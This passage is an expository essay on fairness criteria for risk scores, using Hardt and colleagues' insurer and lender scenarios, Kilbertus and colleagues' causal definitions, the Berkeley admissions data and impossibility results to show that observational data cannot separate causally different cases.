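The formula R̃ = R* − A is the same in both columns. Subtracting A removes a group term from R* in Scenario I, but in Scenario II, where R* has no group term, it adds one that handicaps group 1. An oblivious test uses only the fact that R̃ equals R* minus A, so it gives the same result whether the subtraction removes a group term or adds one.

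Hardt and colleagues compare the handicap in Scenario II to affirmative action. In defending equalized odds, they also point out that R* is, roughly speaking, more correlated with A than the outcome is. In this example the correlation with A is 0.83 for R*, 0.76 for Y and 0.54 for R̃. R* has the extra correlation because the most accurate score relies more heavily on whatever distinguishes the groups when the other evidence about a person is noisy. This holds for the numbers in both scenarios, although the lender in Scenario II never looks at the group.

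### Identical and matching ROC curves

R* fails equalized odds, but giving each group its own cutoff can correct this exactly. Hardt and colleagues use ROC curves to show when such a correction is possible. C_a(t) denotes the point on the ROC diagram given by group a's false positive rate and true positive rate at cutoff t.

A score has identical ROC curves if C_a(t) is the same for every group a at every cutoff t. This condition is equivalent to equalized odds for the score, and R̃ meets it. A score has matching ROC curves if the groups' curves contain the same points, even if different cutoffs produce them. R* has matching curves that are not identical.

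The distance between the groups' cutoffs follows from the formula for R̃. The condition R̃ > t means R* − A > t, or R* > t + A. To reproduce a cutoff of t on R̃, the decision maker must therefore use a cutoff of t + 1 on R* in group 1 and t − 1 in group −1. The cutoffs are 2 apart, which we can write as C₋₁(t) = C₁(t + 2). A few points on the shared curve confirm it:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Cutoff on R*, group 1 | Cutoff on R*, group −1 |
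|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 15.9% | 84.1% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 97.7% | 0 | −2 |

The manuscript by Hardt and colleagues instead gives the group cutoffs as t − A and the relation between the curves as C₀(t) = C₁(t − 1), which does not fit its own example. A shift of 1 would suit groups coded as 0 and 1, but the sign would still be wrong. With the printed cutoffs and t = 0, the true positive rates would be 99.9 percent in group 1 and 15.9 percent in group −1, so the correction would widen the gap between the groups instead of closing it. This looks like a misprint, and the proof of Proposition 6.1 doesn't use the formula.

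Most real scores do not have matching curves. If two groups' curves have different shapes, they may meet only at the ends, where the decision maker accepts everybody or nobody. Equalized odds then requires random decisions for some applicants. The four racial groups in the credit data had different curves, so Hardt and colleagues used two cutoffs for each group and decided at random for people whose scores fell between them. In their constructed example, a fixed cutoff for each group is enough. But a score with matching curves can still be what they call "biased according to A", and R* in Scenario I is an example.

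### Which criteria the scores meet

Because the joint distributions match, one table of verdicts serves for both scenarios.

| Criterion | R* | R̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, cutoff 0 | Fails (accepts 92% and 8%) | Fails (accepts 76% and 24%) |
| Equal opportunity, cutoff 0 | Fails (97.7% and 50%) | Holds (84.1% in both) |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Holds |
| Sufficiency | Holds | Fails |
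| Identical ROC curves | No | Yes |
| Matching ROC curves | Yes | Yes |

R* satisfies sufficiency because a score of r means a σ(2r) chance of a good outcome in both groups. With R̃, the chance is σ(2(r + a)), which depends on the group a, so a score of 0 means an 88 percent chance in group 1 and a 12 percent chance in group −1.

R* satisfies sufficiency, but the decisions made by applying a cutoff of 0 to it do not. Among the people accepted, 93.5 percent of those in group 1 and 74.8 percent of those in group −1 have a good outcome.

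Hardt and colleagues interpret sufficiency as a sign that a score makes the best predictive use of the protected attribute, and they doubt that sufficiency protects anyone from discrimination. That interpretation fits Scenario I, where R* includes A as a term. In Scenario II, the lender gets the same result by looking only at wealth.

Someone who thinks that insurers should consider only the driving record, and lenders only wealth, wants R̃ in Scenario I and R* in Scenario II. In both scenarios, equalized odds selects R̃, sufficiency selects R*, and demographic parity at this cutoff rejects both scores. No oblivious criterion can select R̃ in Scenario I and R* in Scenario II, because the joint distribution is the same in both.

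## What makes the two scenarios different?

Hardt and colleagues relied on intuition to separate their two scenarios. An insurer who adjusts a driving record for group membership seemed to them to be profiling, while a lender who looks only at wealth did not seem to discriminate directly. A year later, Kilbertus and colleagues, including Hardt, proposed a formal definition that separates the scenarios by the routes through which group membership influences a score.

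### Unresolved discrimination

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forward, such as A → X3 → Y. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from A to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

To apply the definition, we add the score R* to the causal graph, with an arrow from each of its inputs. In Scenario II, the lender's most accurate score is wealth (X3), so the only path from A to R* is A → X3 → R*. If we accept wealth as a resolving variable, it blocks this path and R* exhibits no unresolved discrimination. In Scenario I, the insurer uses the driving record (X2) and a stand-in for the group (X1), such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. Two paths lead from A to R*, A → X1 → R* and A → Y → X2 → R*. Few people would accept home language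 as a reason to refuse someone insurance, so the path through X1 is not blocked and R* exhibits unresolved discrimination.

To compute R̃, the best score that satisfies equalized odds, the lender subtracts A from wealth. This adds a direct arrow from A to R̃, and no variable lies between them to block that path. The insurer uses the driving record alone, which leaves the path A → Y → X2 → R̃. The insurer's R̃ passes only if we accept Y, safe driving itself, as a resolving variable. Accepting Y means accepting that groups may receive different scores to the extent that they differ in how safely they drive.

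The verdicts therefore depend on which variables we accept:

| Resolving variables | R* in Scenario I | R* in Scenario II | R̃ in Scenario I | R̃ in Scenario II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Wealth | Unresolved | Passes | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Outcome | Unresolved | Unresolved | Passes | Unresolved |
| Wealth and outcome | Unresolved | Passes | Passes | Unresolved |

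The bottom row matches the intuition that insurers should use only the driving record and lenders only wealth, which no oblivious criterion could reproduce.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe the definition without any resolving variables as a causal analogue of demographic parity, and the definition with the outcome as the only resolving variable as an analogue of equalized odds. The causal and statistical versions can disagree. For example, R̃ satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios but passes the causal version only in Scenario I. A score can also depend statistically on A even when no causal path leads from A to the score. Suppose a person's birthplace influences both religion and schooling, and religion has no effect on schooling. A score that uses only schooling would then differ between religious groups but still pass the causal version of demographic parity.

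### Theorem 1

Theorem 1, the main negative result of the 2017 paper, concerns a joint distribution of A, Y and some features, with the resolving variables already chosen. According to the theorem, no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof uses the two scenarios from 2016. With wealth as a resolving variable, R* exhibits unresolved discrimination in Scenario I but not in Scenario II. Because the scenarios share a joint distribution, any observational criterion gives the same result for both and must be wrong about one of them. The proof does not rule out tests that work for particular distributions or under extra assumptions such as faithfulness, which the next section explains.

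The 2017 paper shows Scenario II on the left and Scenario I on the right. Both graphs include X3, labeled X1.

Two steps of the printed proof also need care. In the equations for Scenario I, X3 is the sum of A and the driving record, and R* is a copy of X3. If X3 counts as resolving, it blocks every path to R*, so R* exhibits no unresolved discrimination in either scenario. For the proof to work, the insurer must compute R* directly from the group and the driving record. Kilbertus and colleagues also treat the result for R̃ as immediate, but if wealth is the only resolving variable, R̃ exhibits unresolved discrimination in both scenarios. The outcome has to count as resolving too. With both changes the theorem stands, and the bottom row of the table proves it for both scores.

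The problem with the copied variable would also matter in practice. An insurer could add A to the driving record, store the sum as a "risk grade", and persuade an auditor to accept risk grades as a resolving variable. The verdict would change even though the same people would get insurance. The definition's reliability therefore depends on how well people judge what each variable contains.

### The sceptic and the benevolent view

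Most variables in a real graph have no agreed label, so an auditor also needs a default. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults. Under the sceptical view, every path from A to the score is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, a variable influenced by A that we judge an improper basis for the decision, such as a name.

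The graph for the lender in Scenario II is A → X3 → R*. If nobody has decided how to classify wealth, the sceptic objects to the score because nothing on the path justifies it, while someone with the benevolent view accepts it because nothing on the path is a proxy. They can agree on the arrows and the numbers and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

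The benevolent view can also reproduce the intuitive verdicts on the insurer and the lender, with fewer labels. It only requires classifying the recorded group, and stand-ins such as home language, as proxies. The insurer's R* and the lender's R̃ use the recorded group, and the other two scores do not. The recorded group has to be a separate variable from A because the definition covers only paths that run through a proxy, and would otherwise miss a score that took A itself as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend separating the attribute from its proxies anyway, because decision makers often have only imperfect measurements of it. Another reason is that researchers cannot experimentally assign people a new race or gender, but can easily change the name on an application.

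They use this to define proxy discrimination. A score is free of it if intervening to set the proxy to any value leaves the distribution of the score unchanged. Removing the proxy from the inputs does not always achieve this. Suppose interviewers give two extra points to anyone whose name is typical of group 1, and an employer's score uses the interview rating. If the employer deletes the names, the two points remain in the rating. To remove them, the employer has to keep the names and subtract two points from the ratings of people with such names. Leaving the name out is enough when it doesn't influence any other input.

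The sceptic's remedy can require knowing the protected attribute, A. Suppose A influences an interview rating both directly and through work experience, which we accept as a resolving variable. An employer who knows A can subtract its direct influence and keep the part of the rating due to experience. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example, an employer who doesn't know A has to drop the whole rating, including the part due to experience.

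### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The standard real example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount, the university decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study in the fall of 1973. It admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap in a 1975 article and found that it largely disappeared within departments. The six largest departments show the pattern, in figures from a textbook chapter by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

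| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arises because 51 percent of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7 percent of the women. Freedman and colleagues also averaged the departmental rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. This gives 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Almost all of the reversed gap comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. Without that department,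 both averages are about 33 percent.

Demographic parity clearly fails in the overall figures and roughly holds within most departments. Pearl interprets the question of discrimination as whether sex had a direct effect on admission, apart from its effect on which department a person chose. He imagined women keeping their department preferences but changing their sex on the application form to male. If this would not have changed their chances, the committees did not discriminate directly. Kilbertus and colleagues consider this interpretation consistent with the sceptic's view, with department choice as the resolving variable.

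Comparing rates within departments answers Pearl's question only if nothing else influences both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in an exchange with Bickel, and gave state of residence as an example of such a common cause. Technical preparation could be another. In an invented example, an engineering department admits 80 percent of well-prepared men, 40 percent of poorly prepared men and 60 percent of well-prepared women. If half the men who apply are well prepared, and only well-prepared women apply, the department admits 60 percent of each sex, even though a well-prepared woman has a worse chance than an equally prepared man.

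Bhadane and colleagues responded to Kruskal's objection by treating each notion of fairness as a causal hypothesis, meaning a set of causal models that the data might contradict. One notion requires that the causal graph have no arrow from sex to admission. Another requires that changing applicants' sex, with their department held fixed, not change the admission rate. A stricter, counterfactual notion requires that this change not alter any individual decision.

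If no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, we can test all of these hypotheses by checking whether admission is independent of sex among applicants to the same department. Failing this test indicates unfairness under each notion, but passing it doesn't prove fairness. For example, a committee could flip a fair coin for every applicant and admit men on heads and women on tails. It would admit half of each sex, even though an applicant's sex would determine which side of the coin got them admitted.

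The test is much weaker if a hidden common cause is allowed. It adds two numbers for each department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, or the same share for women if it is larger. The second is the larger of the corresponding shares who applied there and were rejected. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, no model without a direct effect of sex fits the data. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million samples from the distributions compatible with the Berkeley records, and none had a sum above 1. They concluded that one cannot determine from these data whether the admissions were fair.

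This result was almost inevitable with these data. The largest sum in the table above is about 0.32, for department C. Even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female ones, the largest sum would be only about 0.44, because no department received a large enough share of the applicants. A hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain that pattern without direct discrimination. Assuming that hidden factors have only moderate effects could support firmer conclusions from the same records, but that assumption would have to be defended on other grounds.

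### Does department choice resolve the matter?

Even if the committees treated men and women alike, it remains open whether department choice should count as a resolving variable. Bickel and his coauthors attributed the pattern of applications to women's earlier socialization and education. Many women may have preferred the subjects with more competition for places. But some departments may have discouraged women from applying, or had a reputation for treating them badly. The records contain only sex, department and decision, so they would look the same in either case.

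The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* refers to a May 1969 message in which the committee drew attention to the academic community's differential treatment of women. It noted that only 15 women were full professors at Berkeley. A woman choosing a graduate program might reasonably have taken this into account, though the figure doesn't show that any particular department turned women away.

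Labeling a variable as resolving matters a great deal under the definition of unresolved discrimination, because a resolving variable blocks every path that passes through it. Suppose that hostile treatment steered women away from some departments, giving the path sex → hostile treatment → department choice → admission. If department choice counts as resolving, it blocks this path just as it would block one through personal interests. An auditor could keep the path through hostile treatment open by adding both interests and hostile treatment to the graph as influences on department choice and accepting only interests as resolving, but this would require information that nobody recorded in 1973.

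The facts of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* fit a graph of the same shape, race → diploma → promotion, and the Supreme Court in effect refused to accept the diploma as a resolving variable. At Berkeley, an inquiry could reasonably treat department choice as given if it examined only the committees' conduct, but not if it examined the whole university.

### The moral premise

Theorem 1 takes the labels as given, so it cannot establish that wealth is a better basis for a decision than race. A later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), describes formal definitions of fairness as mere candidates that may capture part of what some people consider fair in a given context. One can accept the theorem but reject the premise that the insurer and the lender differ morally, and people with opposing views have serious arguments for doing so.

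Some hold that wealth shaped by past injustice is no better a basis for lending than race. If earlier lenders refused mortgages to the grandparents of group −1, a lender who looks only at wealth today passes on the effects of that refusal. Hellman's argument about compounding injustice supports this view. *Classification* sees cause for concern both when a decision maker spitefully considers group membership and when decisions reflect an existing inequality in society, although in the second case the source of the discrimination may be outside the decision maker's control. One difficulty for this view is that R̃ is a crude correction, since it gives every member of group −1 the same bonus, whether or not past injustice made that person poorer. At a cutoff of zero, about three quarters of the additional borrowers it accepts from that group would default, which may leave them worse off.

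For someone who holds this view, wealth is not a resolving variable, and R* is objectionable in both scenarios. R* also violates equalized odds in both, so the 2016 pair gives this person no reason to think the criterion is wrong about R*. But the objection to wealth depends on a historical claim that is not in the table. If the groups were age groups, and the younger one had had less time to save, the lender's numbers could be the same without any past injustice. Anyone who would judge that case differently needs information beyond the joint distribution, as Hardt and colleagues did.

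Others accept the use of any predictor, including group membership, as long as it is used accurately. In Scenario I, a driver from group −1 poses a greater risk than a driver from group 1 with an identical record. An insurer who ignores this makes some safe drivers pay for the accidents of others. The usual reply is that the driver from group −1 may well be safe, and cannot escape a penalty based on what other members of the group do. Someone unpersuaded by that reply will accept R* in both scenarios and reject the sceptic's definition, under which no label can make a direct arrow from A to the score acceptable.

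The theorem still holds, but it matters little in practice to this person, who asks only whether the score uses the recorded features as accurately as possible. The answer depends only on the joint distribution of the features, the score and the outcome, so an observational test can, in principle, settle the question.

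## Would more data or more features remove the problem?

As in the hiring example, records of more people won't help an auditor tell the insurer from the lender. They only make the estimates of the joint distribution more precise, and Hardt and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows that distribution exactly.

Adding features does not distinguish the two situations in the 2016 pair, even though it gives an auditor information that oblivious criteria ignore. Suppose the auditor asks for all three features: the group marker X1, the driving record X2 and wealth X3. The insurer has no data on wealth, but it can add a column X3 = X1 + X2. The lender has only wealth, but it can add X1 = A and X2 = X3 − A. The two files now have the same columns and the same joint distribution, with X3 = X1 + X2 for every person. As Hardt and colleagues pointed out, both causal graphs fit the full table.

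Column headings such as "wealth" would show which numbers are measured and which are computed. But a heading is information about where the file came from, and files with identical frequencies can have different headings.

Adding features to a dataset can let an auditor work out the scoring formula. In most datasets the features don't obey an exact equation like X3 = X1 + X2, so an auditor who has every input to the score can compare applicants who differ in only one input and see how the score changes. But even the complete formula doesn't show how group membership influences the inputs.

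### Two fair coins

Suppose an automated system decides who sees an advertisement for a programming job. Let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let U be 1 for people with high coding skill and 0 for everyone else. There are equally many men and women, and half of each sex is highly skilled, so A and U are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The auditor's file contains A and two features, X1 and X2, but not U. The system shows the ad to everyone with X1 = 1.

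The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", so A ⊕ U is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they are equal. Two worlds, numbered 3 and 4 to keep them apart from the two employers, differ in how the features arise:

| A | U | World 3: X1 = A ⊕ U, X2 = U | World 4: X1 = U, X2 = A ⊕ U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X1 = 0, X2 = 0 | X1 = 0, X2 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | X1 = 1, X2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | X1 = 1, X2 = 0 | X1 = 0, X2 = 1 |
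| 1 | 1 | X1 = 0, X2 = 1 | X1 = 1, X2 = 0 |

In World 3, the ad goes to skilled men and unskilled women, and X2 is an accurate test score. In World 4, the ad goes to skilled people of both sexes, and X2 is a test score that a clerical error has reversed for every woman.

Each row covers a quarter of the population. The last two rows swap places between the worlds, but the auditor can't detect the swap because they can't see U. In both worlds the file contains the same four combinations of A, X1 and X2 in equal proportions.

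Demographic parity holds in both worlds, because half of the men and half of the women see the ad. Among people with X2 = 1, all of the men and none of the women see the ad in both worlds, so comparing people with the same X2 doesn't distinguish the worlds either. Yet switching a person's A while leaving U alone would reverse the decision for everyone in World 3 and for nobody in World 4. The auditor may know the complete decision rule, which is to show the ad if X1 = 1, and still not know which world is the real one.

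### An impossibility theorem

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair, with different labels, to prove that no observational measure can quantify how much disparity remains after exempting whatever the critical features account for. A feature is critical if the job requires it even when the groups differ on it, such as a coding test for a software engineer. Critical features are closely related to resolving variables.

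They set six requirements for such a measure:

1. It is zero if changing the group, with all hidden factors fixed, never changes the decision.
2. It is positive if the decision carries information about the group that the critical features lack.
3. It is positive in World 3 if group membership is not a critical feature. It is zero if the hidden factors divide into two sets such that, given the critical features, the group and the first set are independent of the decision and the second set.
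4. If no feature is critical, it equals the total disparity.
5. It never rises when a feature becomes critical.
6. It is zero if every feature is critical.

Theorem 3 in their paper states that no observational measure meets all six requirements. The proof treats the test score X2 as critical and the group as not critical. A measure must then be zero in World 4 to meet the first requirement and positive in World 3 to meet the third. An observational measure has to give the same number in both worlds, so it fails at least one of these requirements. Dutta and colleagues also noticed that the third requirement is enough by itself. If no feature is critical, a measure must be zero in World 4 to meet the second half of that requirement and still be positive in World 3 to meet the first half.

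Dutta and colleagues proposed a measure that gives the correct values, 1 bit in World 3 and 0 bits in World 4, but computing it requires the true causal model. (One bit is the information in one flip of a fair coin.) The observational measures they examined as substitutes err in different directions. Unique information counts only the information about group that the decision reveals by itself and the critical features do not. It gives 0 bits in both worlds, so it misses the problem in World 3. Conditional mutual information measures how strongly group and decision depend on each other among people with the same critical features. It gives 1 bit in both worlds, which is right for World 3 but a false alarm in World 4.

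Someone can escape the theorem by rejecting the third requirement, and there is some reason to reject it. If U is coding skill, World 3 hides the ad from every skilled woman. But if U is a coin toss, every woman had the same even chance as every man, and it is hard to say whom the rule wronged. Dutta and colleagues had used a weaker requirement in earlier work, partly because a random coin flip might not count as discrimination. The moral difference between the worlds therefore depends on what U stands for, which the auditor also cannot learn from the columns.

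### Are the coincidences contrived?

A critic can object that these pairs match only because someone tuned the numbers, and for the coins this is correct. If 60 percent of people were highly skilled, the system in World 3 would show the ad to 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while the system in World 4 would show it to 60 percent of each. The auditor could then tell the two worlds apart.

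Two systems that treat people differently can produce the same data without coincidence if both aim for the same acceptance rate. Suppose an employer wants 60 percent of each sex to see an ad, and ranks everyone by skill. One system shows the ad to the top 60 percent of each sex. Another shows it to the top 60 percent of men and the bottom 60 percent of women. An auditor who records only sex and decision would get the same table for both, although under the second system a change of sex would reverse the decision for 80 percent of people.

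The theory of causal graphs makes the critic's objection precise. A graph without hidden common causes implies certain independences. In A → X → Y, for example, A and Y are independent given X. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. The chain A → X → Y is Markov equivalent to the reversed chain A ← X ← Y and to A ← X → Y, where X causes both A and Y. The chain is not equivalent to A → X ← Y, which implies that A and Y are independent overall but allows them to be dependent given X.

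Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the causal graph implies. If it holds and there are no hidden common causes, the independences in the data determine the graph up to Markov equivalence. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, gave an example of how faithfulness can fail. In a version of their example with people, membership in a group adds 3 points to one rating and 2 points to another, and a score subtracts twice the first rating and adds three times the second. The group's total effect on the score is −6 + 6 = 0, so the score is independent of the group even though two causal paths connect them. They remarked that such exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs the variables to produce it.

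The insurer and the lender are not Markov equivalent, as Kilbertus and colleagues pointed out when they used the pair to prove their Theorem 1. The same joint distribution can therefore arise from both only if faithfulness fails in at least one of them. For the lender, the most accurate score, R*, is wealth, and the graph A → R* → Y implies that the group A and repayment Y are independent given R*. For the insurer, A influences Y, and both influence R*, so the graph implies no independence among the three. A and Y are still independent given R* in the insurer's data, which violates faithfulness because the insurer's graph does not imply that independence.

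The insurer's graph, A → Y → R̃, implies that R̃, the best score that satisfies equalized odds, is independent of the group given the outcome. The lender's graph does not imply this independence, but it holds in the lender's data too. An analyst who trusts faithfulness would therefore choose the lender's graph after studying A, Y and R*, and the insurer's graph after studying A, Y and R̃, even though the data cover the same people both times.

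### Scores that cancel by design

In response to the objection that such examples are contrived, Kilbertus and colleagues argued that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. The most accurate score already includes everything that group membership reveals about the outcome, so Y is independent of A given that score, whatever the causal graph. If the share of safe drivers in a group changes, the independence returns once the insurer refits the score. An equalized-odds score is independent of A given Y because its designer imposed that constraint.

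A thermostat does something similar. The furnace runs more on cold days, so the indoor temperature hardly varies with the outdoor temperature, even though cold air cools the house. Someone who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the weather has no effect on the indoor temperature.

Baer and colleagues worked through such a case for loans. In their model, race influences an applicant's credit rating, and the rating influences repayment, which can take any numerical value. If faithfulness holds, no score that uses the rating can satisfy equalized odds. To satisfy it, they had to feed race directly into the score, so that its direct influence offsets its influence through the rating. They also had to add random noise to the scores of the group whose ratings vary more. They took this as evidence against equalized odds in such cases. Their example also shows that a lender trying to comply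 with a fairness rule can produce the cancellations that the critic considers unlikely.

Scores used in practice are only roughly optimal, so the independence is only approximate, and a large enough sample would in principle reveal the weak dependence that remains. This doesn't help the auditor much, because the dependence shows that the designer's score falls slightly short of optimal, and an insurer's and a lender's scores can fall short by the same amount.

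### Tables without any independence

The objection about coincidences also assumes that the data normally settle the graph when nobody has tuned anything. For three variables that all depend on one another, they don't. The chain rule of probability allows us to split a joint distribution in any order:

P(A, Y, Ŷ) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(Ŷ | A, Y) = P(A) × P(Ŷ | A) × P(Y | A, Ŷ)

Each way of splitting the joint distribution corresponds to a causal graph in which earlier variables influence later ones. Three variables can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which gives six graphs. None of these graphs implies an independence, so all six are Markov equivalent, and a table without independences is faithful to all of them.

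The lender's table from the beginning has this property, and we can check one of its cells. Half of the applicants are in group 0, 80 percent of these repay, and 75 percent of the repayers get the loan, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30. If we take the loan decision first, 68 percent of group 0 get the loan and 88.2 percent of those repay, which gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.882 = 0.30.

The orders have different practical consequences. If some applicants are already better at repaying and the lender detects this, accepting everyone in group 1 would leave that group's repayment rate at 40 percent. Suppose instead that getting a loan helps people keep up with all their debts. Then, if no hidden factor influences both the decision and repayment, accepting everyone in group 1 would raise the rate to 71 percent, the current rate among members who get loans.

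More features can make the problem worse. If ten columns have no independences among them, all 3,628,800 possible causal orders fit the data. Observational data therefore normally leave the causes ambiguous. The exact coincidences are needed only to make two graphs match when one implies an independence that the other does not.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. It sorts questions into three layers, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. "How often do women see the ad?" belongs to the first layer and can be answered by observation. "How often would people see the ad if we set everyone's test score to 1?" belongs to the second, because it is about an intervention. "Would this woman, who did not see the ad, have seen it if she had been a man?"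 belongs to the third, because it is counterfactual. Answering it requires comparing what happened to her with something that did not happen.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one layer almost never determine all the answers on a higher layer. Here "almost never" means that the exceptional causal models make up a share of zero among all possible models, just as a line drawn across a square takes up none of its area. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computing time changes this. They connect the result with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage "no causes in, no causes out".

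One of their invented examples shows how much the first two layers can differ. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But doctors mostly prescribe it to people with a symptom that only naturally resistant patients develop. If everyone had to take the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it.

Worlds 3 and 4 differ only on the third layer. If an experimenter could assign A at random, then in both worlds half of each group would see the ad, and X1 and X2 would have the same joint frequencies. The experimenter would have to know each person's U, for instance by retesting their coding skill, to discover that skilled women miss the ad in only one of the worlds.

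The data can still determine the answers to some causal questions, because the theorem concerns a higher layer as a whole, not every question on it. A researcher who can supply all or part of a causal graph can often answer many more.

### When observational data narrow the options

Knowing the order of events rules out many graphs. Nothing in a loan application changes an applicant's race, so if A is race, it comes first, and only two of the six possible orders for the lender's table remain. If the lender decides before anyone repays, only one is left. But that order isn't enough to conclude that lending to everyone in group 1 would raise its repayment rate to 71 percent. If the lender chose applicants by income, which the auditor's file omits, income would influence both the decision and repayment, and the true rate might still be 40 percent.

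The auditor therefore also needs to know whether there are hidden common causes. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) explains that whether data can answer a causal question typically depends on where the hidden common causes are in the causal graph. It illustrates the value of measuring a common cause with a system that decides which teachers to fire, and that may be biased against teachers whose classes start the year at a low level. The firing rate is 5.8 percent for teachers with weak classes and for those with strong ones, so a simple comparison finds no bias. But the school's neighborhood influences both the level of the class and the decision to fire. After adjusting for neighborhood, the rates are 13 percent for weak classes and 4.4 percent for strong ones.

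One additional column reveals the bias here because Makhlouf and colleagues assumed that the neighborhood influences class level and that nothing else influences both class level and firing. If the column held the same numbers but recorded a consequence of class level, such as complaints from parents, the unadjusted comparison would give the total effect of class level, which is zero. Adjusting for complaints would remove the part of that effect that works through them. Adding a feature therefore helps only if the auditor knows where it belongs in the causal graph.

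Dependences and independences can also rule out graphs, but dependences do so more reliably. In the lender's table, the groups repay at different rates even among people who received the same decision. This rules out any graph that has no hidden common causes and in which the decision is the only link between group and repayment. That conclusion doesn't require assuming faithfulness, whereas inferring a missing arrow from an independence does. The assumption is least safe for scores that someone has optimized.

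The most informative pattern is two variables that are unrelated overall but related once a third is held fixed. In Baer and colleagues' loan model, the interest rate is unrelated to race among all borrowers, but the two are related among borrowers who repay, because each influences repayment. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, the only graph of these three variables that fits this pattern has arrows from race and interest rate into repayment. Causal discovery algorithms search for such patterns.

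Hardt and colleagues' graph of the insurer's scenario also has a problem with time order. It has an arrow from the outcome to the driving record, but an insurer wants to predict future accidents from past driving. Baer and colleagues criticized a similar example, about programmers and the websites they visit, for the same reason. They thought it more realistic that a hidden trait influences both the feature and the later outcome.

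We can repair the insurer's scenario by making carefulness a hidden trait that influences both the past record and the future outcome. Suppose 88 percent of group 1 and 12 percent of group −1 are careful, and 95 percent of careful drivers and 25 percent of careless ones will avoid accidents. The driving record alone then no longer satisfies equalized odds, because the outcome is only an imperfect indicator of carefulness. But the most accurate score is still the record plus the group term, and the chance of a good outcome at a score of R* is 0.25 + 0.70 × σ(2R*) in both groups. A lender whose applicants have the same distribution of wealth as before, and repay with that same probability at each level of wealth, has the same joint distribution of A, Y and R*. In both scenarios the group comes first, then the features and then the outcome, but still only the insurer adds a group term to its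 score.

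## Can the same records come from real differences and from biased measurement?

The lender and the insurer in the earlier scenarios knew who had repaid and who had driven safely. Courts that use risk scores want to predict who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call this mismatch target variable bias if it differs between groups. Others call it label bias. Y still stands for the recorded outcome, which here is rearrest, and Y* ("Y-star") stands for the outcome courts want to predict, which is reoffending.

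### Two worlds with the same arrests

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and police rearrest 40 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0. In World 5, police catch everyone who reoffends, so the rearrest rates are also the reoffending rates. In World 6, 40 percent of each group reoffend, but police catch only half of the reoffenders in group 0.

The court's records also contain each person's age:

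| | Group 1, rearrest | Group 1, no rearrest | Group 0, rearrest | Group 0, no rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 280 | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| 25 or over | 120 | 480 | 60 | 540 |

A score that uses only age, fitted to these records, is 420/800 = 52.5 percent for people under 25 and 180/1,200 = 15 percent for everyone else. The court flags people whose score is above 50 percent as high risk. (Here Ŷ = 1 is the unwelcome decision.)

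The records are the same in both worlds. World 6 differs only in that 200 of the 800 members of group 0 without a rearrest did reoffend, which the records don't show. Any method of fitting a score to the records therefore produces the same score and the same joint distribution of A, Y and R in both worlds. This ambiguity does not depend on finely tuned numbers, and adding features would not remove it, because some of the people without a rearrest could still have reoffended undetected.

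The tool's true error rates do differ between worlds. If police in World 6 miss young and old reoffenders in group 0 at the same rate, then 140 of the hidden reoffenders are under 25 and 60 are older.

| | Group 1, both worlds | Group 0, World 5 | Group 0, World 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 280/400 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% | 280/400 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 120/600 = 20% | 260/800 = 32.5% | 120/600 = 20% |
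| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 35% | 70% |

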